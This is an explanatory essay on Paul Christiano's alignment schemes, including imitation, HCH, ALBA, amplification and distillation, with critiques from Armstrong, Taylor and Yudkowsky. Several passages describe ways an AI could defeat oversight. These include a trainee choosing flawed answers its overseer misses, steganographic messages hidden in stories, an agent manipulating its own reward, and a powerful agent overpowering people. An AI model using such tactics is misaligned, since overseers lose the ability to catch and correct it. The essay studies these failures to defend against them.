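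A different measure of mismatch can rank the useful robot higher. Suppose it assigns 1 point for changing a fast stack into a slow stack and 10 points for changing a fast stack into a collapse. The person's record then differs from the useful robot's by 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points and from the useless robot's by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points. But someone had to decide that speed matters less than success, which is a judgment about what the task is for. That judgment is easy for blocks but much harder for written answers to open-ended questions, where nobody has a good list of such penalties.

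Christiano thought falling back on maximization was a sensible response, and the only one anyone really understood. The system can infer what outcomes the person wants and pursue them, or a rater can score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. Both approaches bring back the search for high scores that imitation was meant to avoid.

In a later discussion, he explained that a robot may fail to learn the right behavior even when its body is capable of it, for instance because the model is too small, there is too little data, or training gets stuck. He said he had mainly been concerned with imitating an amplified agent, which is a fast agent made slower but more capable by letting it take many steps with memory and tools. A fast learner is unlikely to copy such an agent exactly.

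### Meeting halfway

The human demonstrator could also adapt to the robot. A person who knows the robot is slow can take ten seconds to stack the blocks, and the robot can copy that. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano turned this idea into a game for Hugh, Arthur and a second AI system, Eva, which acts as an evaluator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva tries to tell who made which attempt. Hugh must do the task properly, but within that limit he tries to make Eva think he is Arthur. Arthur has no information about what the task is and only tries to pass for Hugh. In one version of the scoring, Eva gets 1 and Arthur gets −1 if she guesses correctly, and the scores reverse if she is wrong.

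In the block-stacking example, Eva first learns that fast stacks come from Hugh. Hugh then slows down and takes ten seconds. If Arthur still knocks the pile over, Eva identifies both players every time and Arthur scores −1. If Arthur stacks the blocks slowly, Eva can only guess, and Arthur's average score rises to 0. Stacking slowly is now better mimicry than knocking the pile over, though nobody rewarded Arthur for stacking blocks.

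Christiano adapted the game from two existing methods. In generative adversarial networks, one network produces imitations of data such as photographs, and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. In Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 apprenticeship learning method, a program looks for a rule that separates an expert's behavior from every strategy the learner has tried so far. The learner then looks for a strategy that passes as the expert's. Christiano changed the setup by having the expert cooperate.

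He illustrated this in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* with a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva may adopt the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An AI that trains against this rule will waste its time chasing stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's total in some other way. In the cooperative version, the human player inspects Eva's rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring as well as possible. Eva then learns a new rule and the process repeats. (She has to train against all the strategies that have appeared so far, since otherwise the players could go around in circles.)

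Arthur can learn from the game only the "intersection" of Arthur's abilities and Hugh's, which can be much less than either has alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection can't move at all. To define the intersection, Christiano considered the case where training fails and Arthur never learns the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Her rule divides all the ways of doing the task into a set H that she attributes to Hugh and a set A that she attributes to Arthur. Arthur can't find any of the ways in H, and Hugh can't find any of those in A. The intersection can do a task, relative to Eva, exactly when she can't learn any division with both properties.

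Playing every round with a real Hugh would take a lot of work, so Christiano combined the game with the counterfactual loop. Arthur proposes an action and normally takes it. On the rare occasions when the system calls Hugh, it pauses before Arthur acts. Hugh studies the situation and can ask Eva how she will judge, but neither of them has seen Arthur's proposal. Hugh then chooses his own action, and Eva tries to tell which of the two is his. Arthur always chooses the action that would do best if this contest took place.

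The main attraction is that Arthur never optimizes for anything in the outside world. All the planning toward results happens in Hugh's decisions. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

The game needs an Eva whose rules Hugh can understand, which is easy when her rule is about stars but hard when it depends on thousands of subtle features. Experiments with generative adversarial networks had shown that the two networks must stay roughly equal in strength. The intersection may be weaker than either player, so the game needs bootstrapping to use all of Arthur's abilities. Christiano was less sure that bootstrapping would work here than for approval-directed agents.

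### The learners Christiano planned for

Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, although only a small minority of researchers worked on it by name. Object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. The main exceptions were ordinary reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, though he cited a recent Go result that came from copying experts. He thought imitation methods were unlikely to become dangerous as they grew, but they might stop working, in which case developers would replace or supplement them.

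His examples support only a limited conclusion, because a system that copies a person's label for a photograph copies one short answer to a fixed question, while a copycat has to reproduce long sequences of choices, where differences in ability matter more. Christiano noticed in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers already made allowances for their systems without saying so, by picking tasks the systems could do and demonstrating them in ways the systems could copy.

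All these systems learned from labels or scores, and many researchers expected that to change. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano quoted the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who had written that everyone in the field agreed the future was in unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels. The hope for AI control was that a machine would discover the concepts people use, so that users could state what they wanted in those terms.

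Christiano advised against counting on unsupervised learning to avoid the mistakes in human labels. A system trained on labels to recognize which scenes contain people should match those labels more closely as it improves, including the labellers' mistakes. An unsupervised system might instead learn which scenes *really* contain people, but nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, and it was even less clear what such a system would learn for a concept like "what Hugh wants". He preferred to assume only that people could train systems to be good at tasks on which they can give feedback. He also expected reinforcement learning, which he defined broadly, to stay relevant, because many unsupervised methods build useful representations but still need supervised training to produce useful behavior.

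This was again advice about research rather than a forecast. He did expect machines to learn the meaning of a new word quickly and to use data extremely efficiently. Most AI researchers he asked expected that progress in unsupervised learning would let machines correctly understand and carry out users' plain-language instructions. He called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not.

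### Eleven assumptions

Christiano's proposals depend on assumptions that he made in different posts and with different degrees of confidence. Some of them matter mainly for ALBA.

- (a) A machine can learn human judgment as a prediction problem, by guessing what a person would say or do.
- (b) Background knowledge can replace most direct feedback, as in the example of the boxes.
- (c) Adequate predictors of human judgment will exist by the time AI is broadly human-level.
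- (d) Judging single acts is easier than stating goals.
- (e) A system's ability comes from training on reward, in Christiano's broad sense of the term.
- (f) Developers can throttle a learner, which means limiting its ability through its size, training time or computation, and can then raise that ability slowly.
- (g) The overseer stays stronger than the agent in training.
- (h) Exact mimicry fails where the abilities of person and machine differ.
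- (i) Learning from unlabelled data is an aid to reinforcement learning, rather than a separate foundation for AI control.
- (j) Even a vague model of people yields acceptable behavior, because it takes very little understanding to guess, for example, that users don't want to be killed.
- (k) Extra thinking time adds ability to an agent, and developers can train that ability back into a fast one.

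## How does ALBA build a strong agent from a weak one?

In the first version of bootstrapping, from December 2014, Hugh rates Arthur's actions with Arthur's help. Hugh's rating of an action is whatever he would say if Arthur stopped and asked him instead of acting. Before replying, Hugh may question a second copy of Arthur. This copy is also approval-directed, so it gives the advice Hugh would rate highest, and Hugh can consult a third copy while rating that advice. The definition of a rating includes this whole endless chain before Arthur takes any action.

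At first, a real Arthur knows little about Hugh's judgment and isn't much help. But the system occasionally requests a real rating from Hugh, Arthur learns from it, and Hugh has a slightly better assistant next time. Christiano expected the overseer and the agent to improve together until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limited them. He left open how fast Arthur could safely improve. ALBA, published fourteen months later, breaks the process into rounds and limits how much stronger the agent can get in each.

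### People consulting people

Shortly before ALBA, Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (29 January 2016) named the limit that bootstrapping is supposed to approach. It describes a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

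A commenter asked how the chain could ever end, since nobody does any work if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. Another commenter replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can handle and split up the rest. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, illustrates this with a multiplication problem. To find 351 × 5,019, Hugh can ask three copies for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. They return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and Hugh adds these up to get 1,761,669.

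Estimates of what such a tree of people could do are guesses. One commenter proposed a tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. That makes about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to stored material, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Two years earlier, in *Capability amplification* (2 October 2016), Christiano had used nearly the same case as an example of a hard problem. If nobody in the tree has time to understand general relativity, the tree has to write a good textbook on it using an understanding that is spread over many people and that no one person has.

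Christiano defined versions of HCH that people could build, unlike HCH itself. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A searches for the output that a person would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably use all of its learner's ability, but that HCHᴾ probably couldn't use all of its predictor's. This fits his worry about robots that copy people's failures. ALBA is closer to max-HCHᴬ because its agents learn from scores.

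### The learner ALBA starts from

ALBA takes a learning algorithm as given and adds a procedure for deciding what to train it on. The algorithm has to solve a one-step problem, over and over. In each episode:

- it receives an input *x*;
- it produces an output *y*;
- it receives an observation *o*, which is any further information about what happened;
- a reward *r* measures how good the output was, but the algorithm usually doesn't get to see it.

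*Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), a Future of Life Institute article that quotes Christiano, describes a phone that alerts its user to a calendar event during a call. In this example, *x* is the call and the event, *y* is the decision to alert the user, and *o* might be the user silencing the phone. An evaluator at Google determines *r* by studying the record and asking the user about the interruption.

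Each episode's reward depends only on that episode's output, so the problem has only one step. This keeps ALBA's agents act-based, since all foresight has to come from the overseer.

Learning from rewards that are usually missing is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent should do well in every episode, including the great majority that nobody scores, so it needs to learn from its observations in those too. If the phone's user often silences it after an alert, and the few scored cases of this kind got low scores, the phone can treat silencing as a bad sign in unscored episodes.

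*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn et al., 2017) tested a method for a related problem, in which rewards are available in some settings and missing in others. An agent first learned the task where it could see rewards. The method then treated the agent's behaviour there as a demonstration and used it to infer what the agent should aim for elsewhere. On control tasks performed from camera images, the extra practice without rewards helped the agent generalize, and the method beat the simpler approach of fitting a reward function to the labelled data. The Future of Life Institute called it the first tractable algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The result is encouraging for ALBA, but the reward in these experiments measured success at a physical task, and ALBA needs such a method to work when the reward is an overseer's opinion of an answer.

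In Davey's article, Christiano suggested scoring the decisions where feedback would reduce uncertainty most. Each evaluation is then more informative than in the counterfactual loop, which picks episodes at random. However, this approach misses confident mistakes, so it makes sense to keep some random checks.

### The algorithm

ALBA alternates between Aⁿ, a fast agent trained in round *n*, and Bⁿ, a slow but stronger overseer built from that agent. The first overseer, B⁰, is a person. Each round also sets a limit on the learner, cⁿ, which rises from round to round.

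```
B⁰ = a person
for n = 1 to N:
    Aⁿ = Distill(Bⁿ⁻¹, cⁿ)
    Bⁿ = Amplify(Aⁿ)
return Aᴺ

Distill(overseer, limit):
    agent = a new learner, throttled to limit
    for each training episode:
        x = the next input
        y = agent's output for x
        o = what the agent observes afterwards
        in a small fraction of episodes:
            r = overseer's score for y, given x
        train agent on x, y, o, and r if there is one
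    return agent

Amplify(agent):
    to answer a question:
        put the question in an external memory
        until there is a reply:
            show agent a small part of the memory
            carry out the one instruction it chooses
        return the reply
```

Distillation makes a system faster but usually somewhat weaker, because the new agent can do only what its overseer can judge and its learning algorithm can learn. Repeating distillation alone would produce weaker and weaker agents. Amplification makes a system more capable but slower. ALBA works only if each round of amplification adds more ability than the next distillation loses.

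ALBA limits the learner's capability with the throttle cⁿ because the overseer has to remain more capable than the agent it is training. If cⁿ is too high, the learner may find outputs that Bⁿ⁻¹ scores highly by mistake. If it is too low, the learner can't learn enough from Bⁿ⁻¹, and the round is wasted. ALBA needs a value between these extremes, but the algorithm doesn't include a way to find one.

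*Capability amplification* gives an example of how thinking longer can help. An agent that takes one second per answer can't say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. When a person asks how to measure solubility, the agent answers that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed amount of water. It can also answer that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The agent could supply all the facts needed but couldn't combine them in one step. Christiano proposed allowing the amplified system up to a day, which is enough for 86,400 one-second calls in a row and far more in parallel.

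### One instruction at a time

A person decides what to ask in the solubility example, but in ALBA's later rounds the agent has to decide this itself. Christiano's method for organizing this work was annotated functional programming. The material is stored in an external memory made of messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy of the agent sees a few messages at a time and chooses one instruction. The system carries it out, and the copy sees the result and chooses again.

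Christiano's program for trying this out, described in his *alba* code repository, has only a handful of instructions:

- `view` opens the message behind a pointer.
- `ask` starts a new copy of the agent, sends it a question and returns its reply.
- `ask@` sends a follow-up question to a particular existing copy.
- `reflect` returns a pointer to the copy that is doing the asking.
- `reply` ends the copy's work and sends its answer to whoever asked.

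Pointers let an agent work on things far too big for it to see, such as Ought's example of a list of a million items, which no worker could read in a few minutes. An agent can write "sort the list #1" without looking inside #1, and other copies can open it piece by piece. Each copy has a limited budget of operations so that the process can't run forever. A copy that asks a question gives part of its budget to the copy that answers, and gets back whatever is left. A copy that runs out of budget has to reply at once, though it can reply that it needed more.

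The memory is functional in the programming sense, meaning that nothing in it ever changes. Sorting a list, for example, produces a new list and leaves the old one as it was. Copies of the agent don't change either, so after copy @7 answers a question, the program returns a pointer to a new copy, @8, which remembers the exchange.

These restrictions follow from the way ALBA trains its agents. The overseer scores one output at a time, and each instruction is one output. For the score to be meaningful, the overseer must be able to tell whether the instruction is sensible from the part of the memory it is shown. If a program could overwrite its memory, an agent might propose replacing the number in cell 40 with a 7. Whether that helps would depend on which other parts of the program read cell 40 later, perhaps after thousands of steps, so the overseer would have to understand the whole program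 to score this one instruction.

If nothing can change, an instruction can affect the rest of the work only through the reply that the copy sends. Ought pointed out that this gives every copy the same simple job of returning whatever would most help the one that asked. An overseer can judge whether a question helps answer the one above it without knowing the top-level question. Christiano thought there was little room to depart from this design without making it much uglier, because the first agent would already have to know any rule about when to change shared memory.

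In the autumn of 2016 he added another layer, called meta-execution, in which the agent makes a decision indirectly, through many smaller ones. The system asks the agent to work out, through the same process, what an agent in a given state should do after a given input, rather than asking it directly what to do. Even reading off the result can be split into small questions, such as "What is the first character of the string?"

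### Two rounds, worked through

Suppose a town has to replace 20 buses and wants an AI system that can say whether electric buses would cost less than diesel ones over twelve years. (The figures are invented.)

In the first round, a person trains A¹ to judge small claims, such as whether 20 × 15,000 is 300,000 or whether a sentence agrees with a row in a table. The person also scores small instructions, such as which part of a document to open next or what to ask about it, because A¹ will need to choose these when it works as part of B¹. At ten minutes each, 2,000 scores take about 333 hours.

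In the second round, A² practises giving whole answers. One early attempt is: "The diesel buses would burn 300,000 litres a year at €1.50 a litre, which costs €450,000. The electric buses would use €240,000 worth of electricity a year. The town would save €210,000 a year, or €2.52 million over twelve years, so electric buses are cheaper."

B¹ has to score this answer, using many calls to A¹:

1. Are the multiplications right? Yes.
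2. Do the prices match the town's figures? Yes.
3. What does owning a bus cost, besides fuel? The purchase price, among other things.
4. Does the answer mention the purchase price? No.
5. How much more does an electric bus cost to buy, according to the town's figures? €150,000.
6. Is 20 × €150,000 more than €2.52 million? Yes, it is €3 million.

On these figures, the electric buses would cost the town €480,000 more, so B¹ gives the answer a low score. A¹ might well have approved the answer if it had seen it all at once, since every sum in it is correct. After enough scores like this, A² learns to include the purchase price in a single pass. B² can then use calls to A² to train A³. For example, B² might judge a transport plan for the whole town by treating each bus route as one question.

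Using B¹ to score answers saves a lot of human time. Suppose A² practises on a million questions, B¹ scores one answer in 1,000, and each score takes 100 one-second calls to A¹. The scoring then takes 100,000 calls, or about 28 hours of computing. A person checking the same 100 points at ten minutes each would need almost 17 hours per answer, and more than eight working years for all 1,000 answers.

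The outcome in this example depended on the third question, which asks what an answer leaves out. If the person never taught A¹ to ask it, B¹ will reward answers that omit awkward facts, A² will learn to write them, and the agents that make up B² will accept such answers. Whether ALBA can keep these faults from passing from one agent to the next is a separate question from how it gains ability.

Ability can grow quickly. If amplification always takes 100 calls and each agent perfectly learns its overseer's judgment, B¹ does the work of 100 small human judgments, B² of 10,000, and B³ of a million. Running B³ still takes only 100 calls, because A³ has learned to do in one step what would otherwise take a large tree of people. Without distillation, the same tree would need a million separate judgments, which is why *Capability amplification* describes repeated amplification as easy to specify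 but requiring exponentially more computation. The limit of repeated amplification is a fixed point very similar to HCH. Real agents will lose some ability in each distillation, so ability would grow more slowly than in this example.

### How far can the rounds go?

Christiano restated the general strategy in March 2017 and considered it much more important than ALBA's implementation of it. In the new version, a person, H, remains involved after the first round. The amplified overseer, Hᴬ, might be H thinking for an hour and consulting the fast agent A thousands of times. The strategy was meant to align systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn which actions to take without using an explicit model of the world to plan. In the introduction to his later series *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano called the restatement a general outline whose parts can each use any algorithm.

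The restatement also contains an argument that the rounds won't stall early. Suppose the agents keep improving but never pass a certain ceiling, even though the learning algorithm could. Christiano assumed that for every ceiling short of the maximum, some agent below it has an amplified version above it. He also assumed that a better agent never makes a worse overseer, so once the sequence reaches that agent's level, its next overseer is above the ceiling. Finally, he assumed that training yields an agent at least as capable as the weaker of the overseer and the learning algorithm. Both are above the ceiling, so the next agent is too, which contradicts the supposition.

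The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. A commenter on *Capability amplification* pointed out that a worse agent may produce a better result when amplified than a better agent does. For example, an agent that is excellent at answering questions but poor at splitting them up could make a worse overseer than an agent with the opposite strengths. Christiano knew that abilities don't fall on a single scale. He treated two levels of capability as usually incomparable and called his notion of capability a "leaky abstraction".

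Christiano had also described how the first assumption could fail. Imagine that a person's brain contains a random function *f*. Someone reads the person a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and the person then gives the value of *f* for that string. Nobody can find out the value in any other way. If amplification lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will reveal the value of *f* for a string of N + 1 digits. Christiano didn't mind if *f* was just noise, because other noise would do equally well. If it held information about the person's values, he thought an agent could get by on a rough idea of them at first and learn more later. The problem would be serious if *f* contained something needed for acting effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI system trained some other way might have learned *f* and could outcompete the aligned one.

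Christiano judged amplification less tractable than the other problems he had outlined, and recommended it to researchers with a philosophical bent rather than to machine learning researchers. But in the 2017 restatement he still thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned, state-of-the-art model-free agents. His greatest technical doubt was whether such agents would keep behaving acceptably in situations unlike their training. The strategy also didn't cover systems that plan extensively using an explicit model of the world, and he expected trouble with those too.

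### What it costs

ALBA seems to start at a disadvantage on cost, with an overseer that is hundreds or thousands of times slower than its agent. Christiano's formula for the extra cost of training was

overhead = F₁ + F₂ × F₃

F₁ is the slowdown from learning a reward function and making the agent robust. F₂ is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent. F₃ is the cost of a call to the overseer, measured in calls to the agent. He said he would be happy with values like

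10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

This means calling the overseer once for every 10,000 calls to the agent. At one call per hundred, which he also gave as an example, the same overseer would raise the overhead to 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1010%, so training would take about eleven times the resources. This is why ALBA needs semi-supervised learning to work extremely well.

Training a sequence of agents also takes extra time. If all N agents take equally long to train, the total is N times that of training one. But the early agents are weaker and may need much less training. If each takes a fifth as long as the next, the earlier agents together add less than 25% to the last one's training time (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). If each takes half as long as the next, they add nearly 100%.

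These overheads multiply. With a 20% overhead on every agent and another 25% for the earlier agents, the total is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the resources needed for a single unaligned agent. Christiano would probably have considered that a great success for a first attempt, but it doesn't meet his strict target of a percentage overhead that shrinks towards zero. He had some hope that it would shrink, because a concept like deferring to human control may not get harder to learn as the agent's other tasks get more complicated, and effort spent on a better reward function might also make the agent more useful. He called this plausible but far from certain.

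### One agent instead of many

Christiano also thought that training a series of separate agents was out of step with how people actually build AI systems, and he said he would be surprised if it worked in that form. The restatement therefore includes a version with a single agent, A. While A trains, the overseer consults the current A to decide on the rewards. In effect, today's agent helps oversee tomorrow's, which starts as a copy of today's instead of from scratch. This is close to the 2014 proposal, in which Arthur was always both agent and adviser.

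The single-agent version probably uses fewer resources, but it can get stuck in a bad state that sustains itself. In the bus example, A might develop a slight tendency, as an adviser, to trust any answer containing the words "independently verified". As a writer, A then gets higher rewards for using those words. If A is also rewarded for advice that agrees with the final score, the words become a more reliable guide to the score, and A learns to trust them still more. Eventually A manipulates the reward, which then reinforces the manipulation.

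The definition of HCH has the same weakness. It requires only that each answer be what Hugh would say after consulting HCH, and more than one set of answers may satisfy this. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* imagined an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy of Hugh gave that answer, they would all meet the definition. Christiano agreed that bad solutions can exist when questions lead back to one another, and said that someone would have to rule them out.

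In the original sequence, A¹ is finished before A² starts training, so A² can exploit a weakness in A¹ but can't make it worse. Christiano proposed to recover some of this protection with a single agent by having H sometimes judge without A's help or consult an older version of A, a technique already used to stabilize self-play. He acknowledged that both remedies bring back the sequence of agents in another form. A single agent also has no separate rounds, so there is no obvious way to throttle it round by round. He preferred to work with the explicit sequence first, until people understood it well.

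### What the code did

Christiano published a program for ALBA along with his ideas. On a January 2017 slide, he presented its central function as `hopefully_aligned_agent`. The function takes an expert as input and uses a reinforcement learner that the program imports.

The powerful learning algorithms that ALBA needs were not available to import when Christiano wrote the code, so the file meant for them contains placeholders. The main ALBA function won't work until someone replaces one of these with a real method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. Christiano wrote the code to be precise about how the system would fit together. He warned that it had "deal-breaking problems", marked in the source, and would definitely not be aligned if used with powerful AI.

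The program implements the amplification half of ALBA, with messages, pointers, budgets and meta-execution. A person can play the agent by typing `view` and `ask` commands, but cannot write numbers directly.

One version of ALBA runs from start to finish, but it uses a "memoizer" instead of a learner. The memoizer stores every answer in a database, repeats it if exactly the same situation comes up again, and otherwise asks its overseer. With pointers, one stored answer can cover many cases, because when an agent chooses an instruction without opening a pointer, that choice applies whatever is behind the pointer. But a memoizer can't generalize to similar situations, which distillation requires. Christiano wrote that this version would work, but that it would be hard to get it to do anything.

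## Does the argument that ALBA stays aligned hold?

Christiano argued by induction that ALBA stays aligned. He argued that the first agent is "aligned at capacity *c*" and that each agent passes this property to the next. He later explained that an agent has this property if, for every input, it tries to do what its user wants, with competence *c*. A weak agent can therefore make many mistakes and still be aligned.

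The argument uses three claims:

- The human base case: the person who oversees the first round is aligned at ordinary human capacity.
- The oversight lemma: if an overseer is aligned at some capacity, then a learner that is throttled to a lower capacity and trained on the overseer's scores is aligned too.
- The bootstrapping lemma: if an agent is aligned at capacity *c*, then its amplified version is aligned at some capacity above *c*.

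Applying the two lemmas in turn gives every agent an aligned overseer stronger than itself. If both lemmas hold in every round, the last agent is aligned, however many rounds there are.

The conclusion follows from the lemmas, but Christiano argued for them only informally, and small doubts about them add up over successive rounds. If each round had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

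### Can a weak agent be "aligned"?

In *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the induction doesn't preserve a well-defined property, because "aligned" makes little sense apart from capacity. Suppose a reward *r* matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few odd ones that people have thought of. A person trains A¹ on something close to *r*, the amplified A¹ trains A², and so on. Each agent agrees with its overseer, and no agent's goal drifts. Eventually some agent is strong enough to overpower everyone, pushes the world into circumstances nobody had considered, and maximizes *r* there, probably with disastrous results. Armstrong thought one could locate the failure in this last agent, in A¹, or even in the person who trained A¹.

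Christiano replied that an overseer isn't trying to do what people want if it hands *r* to a powerful agent when people can see that maximizing *r* is against their interests. The overseer could have told the agent to leave people in control. Armstrong answered that working out what people want in exotic circumstances seemed to be the core of the problem. Christiano said he didn't know what Armstrong wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could still try his best to help him get it, and that the same would be true if Armstrong were an alien.

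Another participant pointed out that ALBA's agents maximize only their next score, so an agent should be incompetent in unusual circumstances if its overseer is incompetent in them. This makes Armstrong's takeover less likely, but the argument relies on the agent having learned to pursue only its next score.

I think Christiano's definition holds up, but it is very hard to check. In ordinary circumstances, an agent that pursues *r* and an agent that wants to help could get the same scores. Christiano himself said that a trained system may "generalize catastrophically to unseen situations", and Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered it a separate problem, since a learner can generalize badly even from a perfect reward. He was right, but the oversight lemma holds only if both problems are solved.

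The person in the base case would also struggle to behave well on every input, because people get tired and others can talk them into things. Christiano hoped to address this with what he called security amplification, which would turn an agent that behaves badly on a small fraction of inputs into one that does so on a smaller fraction. One idea is to show each worker only small pieces of a problem, because a short message leaves less room for manipulation.

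### The flaw the overseer missed

Christiano himself found a gap in the oversight lemma, which says that a trainee that can't outthink its overseer should do best by giving the overseer what it wants. Even a more capable overseer doesn't notice every flaw, and the trainee may deliberately choose an action whose flaw the overseer has missed.

Suppose an overseer catches 99.9% of flawed answers. If the trainee makes only accidental mistakes, one flawed answer in 1,000 gets through. But a trainee that can generate 10,000 flawed answers, and can predict the overseer's verdict on each, can find about ten that will pass. If one of them would score higher than the best honest answer, training reinforces it. The overseer's average performance therefore matters less than its performance on the worst answer the trainee can find.

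Jessica Taylor, in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a version of a 2016 talk, illustrated this with an AI system that writes stories for a human judge. The system could plagiarize a story from a single source, but detecting the copy may require searching a huge number of books. The system could also hide a secret message in the story, which can take exponentially longer to detect than to write. For example, a writer might hide letters in a text using one of about a trillion rules, each described by 40 binary digits. A checker who doesn't know the rule may have to try them all, and each extra digit doubles the checker's work.

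In both cases, the trainee doesn't need a general advantage over its overseer, because it knows how it produced the story. Christiano had argued in *Abstract approval-direction* that an overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but here the overseer doesn't know how the story was produced. He called the task of closing this gap the informed oversight problem.

Taylor suggested training the system to write both a story and a report that helps the overseer judge it. But the system can optimize the report too, so it has no incentive to disclose plagiarism unless the overseer can tell a false report from a true one.

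The overseer could instead look at how the trainee reached its answer. An overseer who sees the agent's thought processes can use all the information the agent has, but must understand something about how the agent's mind is built (wiki entry, *informed oversight*). ALBA relied on the hope that overseers could do this. In 2018, Christiano suggested that the trainee could share its internal parameters with a second system trained to explain it. Overseers of current models often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that allow this kind of oversight are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

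Another possible fix, proposed by William Saunders in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to make the penalty for a forbidden action inversely proportional to the overseer's chance of detecting it. This requires the overseer to have at least some chance of detection. If a story might have been copied from any of a million books, comparing it with one book at random catches a plagiarist one time in a million. When copying gains the writer one point, a penalty of slightly more than a million points means that copying lowers the writer's expected score.

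ALBA would have trouble using this, because its overseers score only a small fraction of episodes. The trainee could finish training without ever receiving the penalty, so it would need information about the rule from some other source. The penalty is also so large that if the check wrongly flagged even one honest story in 10,000, honest writers would lose about 100 points per story on average.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) gave a more general version of the problem, which he called "X-and-only-X". Anyone can run a program to check that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A careful developer has to solve a new problem before training, while a careless one can just train on the easy test. Yudkowsky wrote the piece in March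 2018, and his employer, MIRI (2018), published it in May with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky thought that exactly imitating a person would avoid the problem, because the copy's outputs would have no properties that the person's outputs lacked. But he expected that such a system would have to be smarter than the person, just as convincingly imitating a particular Go master's moves is harder than beating that master. Christiano agreed, and said his approach didn't depend on perfect imitation. He wanted to solve informed oversight, and then to find the situations in which an agent is especially likely to behave badly, or to show that there are none. Both tasks require an overseer smarter than the agent, which the induction is supposed to supply. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." He thought both were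 hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism.

Christiano later tried to state what the overseer needs. He called a question-answering system "ascription universal" if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. When such an overseer scores action *a* above action *b* and the trainee therefore chooses *a*, the score already reflects all the trainee's information, so there is no reason to trust the trainee's own judgment over it. Universality would therefore repair the reward half of the oversight lemma. Christiano believed the alignment of his later scheme largely depended on whether HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves, has this property, which means the lemma depends on how much amplification can achieve.

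### Errors that multiply

The bootstrapping lemma has a problem because small error rates compound. Suppose A¹ gives a bad answer to 0.1% of questions, B¹ calls A¹ 100 times for each task, and a single bad answer spoils the result. The chance that all 100 answers are good is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so B¹ fails on about 9.5% of its tasks. Suppose also that A² learns to reproduce B¹ perfectly, including its failures. B² calls A² 100 times, so it in effect relies on 10,000 answers from A¹ and succeeds on about one in 22,000 tasks.

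In practice, many errors are less damaging. Someone who gets a sum wrong may notice when a later step doesn't make sense. The arithmetic is most worrying when one part of the system turns against its user, because that part can mislead all the others.

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote. With five copies that each fail 0.1% of the time, the vote goes wrong only if at least three fail together. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million, and a task that needs 100 such votes fails about once in a million attempts. In Christiano's example of a 20% training overhead, an overseer that needed 5,000 calls instead of 1,000 would raise the overhead only to 60%.

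But copies of one model have the same training, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the rest. If all five copies share half of their errors, voting can't reduce the error rate below 0.05%, and B¹ still fails on nearly 5% of its tasks. On hard questions, voting can raise the error rate. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

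Researchers working on language models later ran into the same problem. A model trained against a single reward model learns to exploit that reward model's mistakes, and one defence is to combine the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining scores reduces the exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, because the reward models tend to make similar errors.

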